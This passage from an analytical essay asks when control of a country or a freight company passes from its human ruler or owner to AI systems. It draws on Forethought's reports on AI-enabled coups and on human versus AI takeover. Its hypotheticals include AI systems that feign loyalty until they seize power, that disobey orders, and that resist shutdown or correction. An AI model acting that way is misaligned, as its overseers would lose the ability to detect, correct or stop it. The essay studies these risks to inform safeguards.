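- whether they can locate the process that is causing trouble;
- whether they can observe what it does;
- whether someone has effective authority to act;
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the relevant parts;
- how far important functions depend on the system;
- whether there is an independent fallback.

The list has no scores or weights, but it helps describe the ruler's position. He has the authority, and his technicians can reach the machines. But he can't observe what the systems do or find the part that sells the grain, and he has no fallback even though everything depends on the systems. An off switch does little to solve these problems.

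The freight owner tolerated bad deals that cost her less than the $300,000 it would cost to stop her agent at once. For the ruler, stopping would mean losing the state. He might accept that loss to prevent a massacre, but he won't accept it over grain, so his power of recall gives him no control over the grain.

He could have limited the harm from switching the system off. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and tested changeover procedures. If ten separate systems had each run a tenth of the country, with enough spare capacity to cover for one another, he could have switched off one at a time and learned whether it would let him.

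All of this can happen without the systems resisting him. At the fourth stage they may still let him switch them off, but he would lose too much by doing so.

### Whether a person or the AI has taken over

If a ruler took power by using AI systems to overthrow an elected government, most people would call it a human seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, treats such cases this way. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. The report argues that AI systems far more capable than those of 2025 could replace these people and be loyal to one person.

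The report calls this singular loyalty. It also describes the dangers of secret loyalty and of exclusive access, where a few people have AI capabilities that nobody else can match. In all three cases, the danger is that a person or small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought recommends, among other things, that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

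Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over for itself, and tentatively concludes that the AI might be less bad. A person willing to seize the world is probably worse than most people, and may be vengeful or sadistic. If an AI system seized power, that would mainly show that its developers had failed to make it corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, and would be weaker evidence that it had bad values.

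In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson, who co-wrote the report, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about the same. He calls the coup estimate "very made up". Anyone trying to improve these estimates would have to decide whether a government at the fourth stage counts as a coup or a takeover.

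The classification depends on whom the systems are loyal to, which works well for the seizure itself. If the ruler ordered the coup and the systems would not have attempted it otherwise, he seized power with their help.

It works less well for the years that follow, because loyalty could mean following his literal orders, what he wants now or what he wanted on the day of the coup. Forethought warns that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. Suppose he gave the systems those goals at 40 and wants to restore elections at 70. If they refuse because he once told them never to allow it, the country is still living under the regime he chose, but he has reached the fifth stage.

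The ruler also needs many systems to be loyal to him. Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different AI systems that control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and he thinks it might be very hard for a small group to make sure it could control them all. Even if the ruler's adviser is loyal to him, the harbour system, which another system designed, might not be.

Forethought's report allows that a coup might succeed with AI systems that only pretend to share the leader's aims, until those systems seize power themselves. This would be a human takeover followed by an AI takeover, but that description leaves open when the AI takeover begins. In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, a commenter describes a case where AI systems are almost certain to prevail eventually but for now keep a human leader in place because he is useful in international politics.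 The leader believes he is in charge. The commenter regards it as a matter of definition whether a human or the AI has taken over.

This is partly a matter of definition and partly one of fact. If the leader could have stopped the systems until the fifth year, he had some control until then and lost it afterward. If he could never have stopped them, he had control only at launch, at most, and "human takeover" describes only how the events began.

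One participant in the discussion argues that a successful coup would be good evidence that the AI systems were loyal, since they could have kept the power but gave it back to the leader. Another replies that disloyal systems might still find people useful and keep working through them while gaining more power. The reply seems right about the fourth stage, where the ruler's only evidence that the systems gave the power back is their own report.

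A usurper is also likely to reach that stage sooner than a lawful ruler. A participant in the discussion points out that a coup leader has to trust the AI systems, and can't easily use people to keep them in check because most people oppose him. He replaced soldiers and officials with them so that nobody could refuse his orders, but those people could also have told him if the systems were disobeying.

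Forethought's essay mentions that AI systems might handle some difficult strategic problems better than people, but that a human ruler could do equally well by following AI advice. That is true, but the more he follows advice he can't judge, the less sense it makes to contrast his rule with rule by AI systems.

The classification therefore still holds at the fourth stage only if the systems follow what the ruler now wants. In that case he holds power, although he can't prove it. If they don't, we can learn from the label who began the seizure of power, but not who holds it now. Participants in the discussion note that precautions such as audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring, and openness about what AI systems can do would help against both kinds of takeover. These would also help the ruler, but only if he had left someone able to carry them out.

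### When the ruler can no longer detect departures

One proposal is that control passes to the AI systems when the principal can no longer tell when they have departed from his wishes, since he can hardly correct a departure he doesn't know about. The ruler's case seems to fit this proposal, because his troubles seem to begin when the inspectors retire.

But detection is seldom all or nothing. Suppose the harbour master is still at work and searches one ship in twenty, chosen at random. If ten ships leave with forbidden grain, he has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. If sixty do, he has about a 95% chance. The ruler can therefore detect a large departure from his orders but may well miss a small one, and there is no exact number of ships at which he loses the ability to detect a departure.

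The proposal also gives the wrong answer in some cases. If the systems still do exactly what the ruler wants, he hasn't lost control of the grain to them just because he can't check. At the fifth stage, he can see the ships from his window, so he has detected the departure, but that doesn't give him control.

A principal who can no longer detect departures no longer has good grounds for believing that he is in control. He should treat this as an emergency, because he may already have lost control without knowing it.

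### When he can no longer correct them

A second proposal is that control passes when the principal can no longer correct the systems. This explains the fifth stage better, and it fits the rule in agency law that a principal must be able to instruct and dismiss an agent.

At the fourth stage, though, it isn't obvious what "can" means. The ruler can correct the systems by cutting the power, but this would be disastrous for him, so in practice he can use it only against departures that would be even worse. He may also be able to correct the systems by giving an order, which does him no harm if they obey. He might therefore still be able to instruct them after losing the power to dismiss them.

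The second proposal also doesn't establish when an AI system gains control, only when the ruler loses continuing control. The officer who fired at the bridge couldn't redirect or destroy her missile in flight, but control didn't pass to the missile. If a fault stopped the ruler's orders from reaching the harbour, he would lose control of the grain, but the harbour system wouldn't gain it if it were only repeating last week's schedule.

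### When the systems would resist correction

The third proposal is that control passes when the system would resist correction. This test distinguishes an AI system with an aim of its own from a missile or a jammed machine, and it fits the essay's idea that an AI takeover is mainly a failure of corrigibility.

A system could be disposed to resist even at the first stage, when it only gives advice. If the ruler decided to replace it, it might argue against the decision and still be replaced that day. A system that is willing to resist therefore has control only if its resistance would succeed.

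Some resistance is also desirable. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups, even when a head of state gives the order. Suppose a head of state orders the systems to arrest judges, and they refuse because the order is illegal but carry out all his other orders. He doesn't control whether the judges are arrested, but the systems haven't taken over the country. If they would obey the legislature when it lawfully changed the limits on his power, they are enforcing limits that other people control.

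Whether control passes to AI systems depends on who decides what the law means when it is unclear. Forethought considers training the systems to defer completely to a committee, but warns that the committee could then stage a coup itself. The systems could instead interpret the law themselves, but they might act on a loophole nobody had foreseen. If no person can overrule their interpretation, they hold part of the control over the country, even if they use it well.

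The third proposal therefore needs to add that the resistance must be effective and directed at everyone who might correct the system, not just the ruler. With these additions, it is a reasonable account of when an AI system has taken control. But it would rarely help the ruler notice in time, because he would learn that the resistance was effective only by trying and failing to overcome it.

The second and third proposals can both be right if they describe different events. The ruler loses control when he can no longer correct the systems without consequences he would refuse to accept, and the systems gain it when they would keep to their own course whatever anyone did. Years may pass between the two events, during which neither he nor any AI system is in control and the country runs on old instructions that nobody dares to change.

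### Whether there is a line at all

The ruler could lose control over a country piece by piece, though these proposals treat that control as one thing. He might be unable to change the grain exports but still choose the ambassador. Even on a single matter, he could get his way usually, sometimes or only when the stakes are high. The scale Stix and colleagues propose for loss of control also has degrees.

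But a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Suppose a government has 100 staffed offices, and each year five of them hand all their work to AI systems and let their staff go. Suppose also that the ruler can run the country without the systems as long as at least 60 offices have staff. After eight years, exactly 60 offices still have staff. After nine, only 55 do, and the ruler can no longer switch the systems off without bringing down the state. The ninth year looks just like the eighth, and nobody knows the threshold is 60 because nobody has ever tried a shutdown.

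A real threshold would be less exact, because retired officials might come back and neighbouring countries might help. Still, the example shows that a series of small steps can cross something close to a line, the point where the ruler loses not only control but also the ability to get it back. Before that point, he can treat each loss as a matter of degree and reverse it if he regrets it.

It is hard to establish that anyone has crossed such a line. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human influence as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it. They point out that failing to recover influence for a while doesn't prove that people never will. A ruler who has been powerless for ten years might regain power in the eleventh if engineers rebuild the old payroll.

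Since nobody can see the line clearly, it makes sense to choose an earlier one, as Parliament did for cars. The ruler could require every office to keep at least one independent source of information and to work for one week a year without the AI systems. An office that failed this test would have to hire people before delegating anything more. These rules might be too strict in places, but the ruler would know when he had broken them.

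### A company that agents run

A company can go through the same five stages. The freight company's agent might at first suggest carriers, then book them with the owner's approval, and then book them alone while she checks its reports against her bank statements. After ten years, when nobody at the company could check a forecast or run the business without the agent, she had come close to the fourth stage. If the agent kept leasing trailers after she told it to stop, she would have reached the fifth.

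The owner has more help than the ruler because people outside her company can check what the agent does. Her customers know whether their fish arrived, and an accountant can read the loan agreements. This makes it harder for the agent to depart from her wishes unnoticed, even if she has no staff left to monitor it.

The cost of correction is also limited. If the company is worth $5 million, she would lose at most about that much by closing it, and other carriers would take over its loads. She may be very reluctant to close it, but that is a more realistic option than bringing down the state. If the agent resisted her, its provider could suspend the account, the bank could refuse its payments and a court could put someone else in charge of the business.

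When the owner of a single company loses control, that control is more likely to pass to the provider, the bank or a court than to stay with the agent. That would change if those outsiders depended on AI systems in the same way. If the accountant's software only repeated the agent's reports, and the bank could no longer stop a payment without its own AI agents, the owner would be in much the same position as the ruler. She could find out how far this had gone by asking whether anyone at the bank could still freeze her account by hand.
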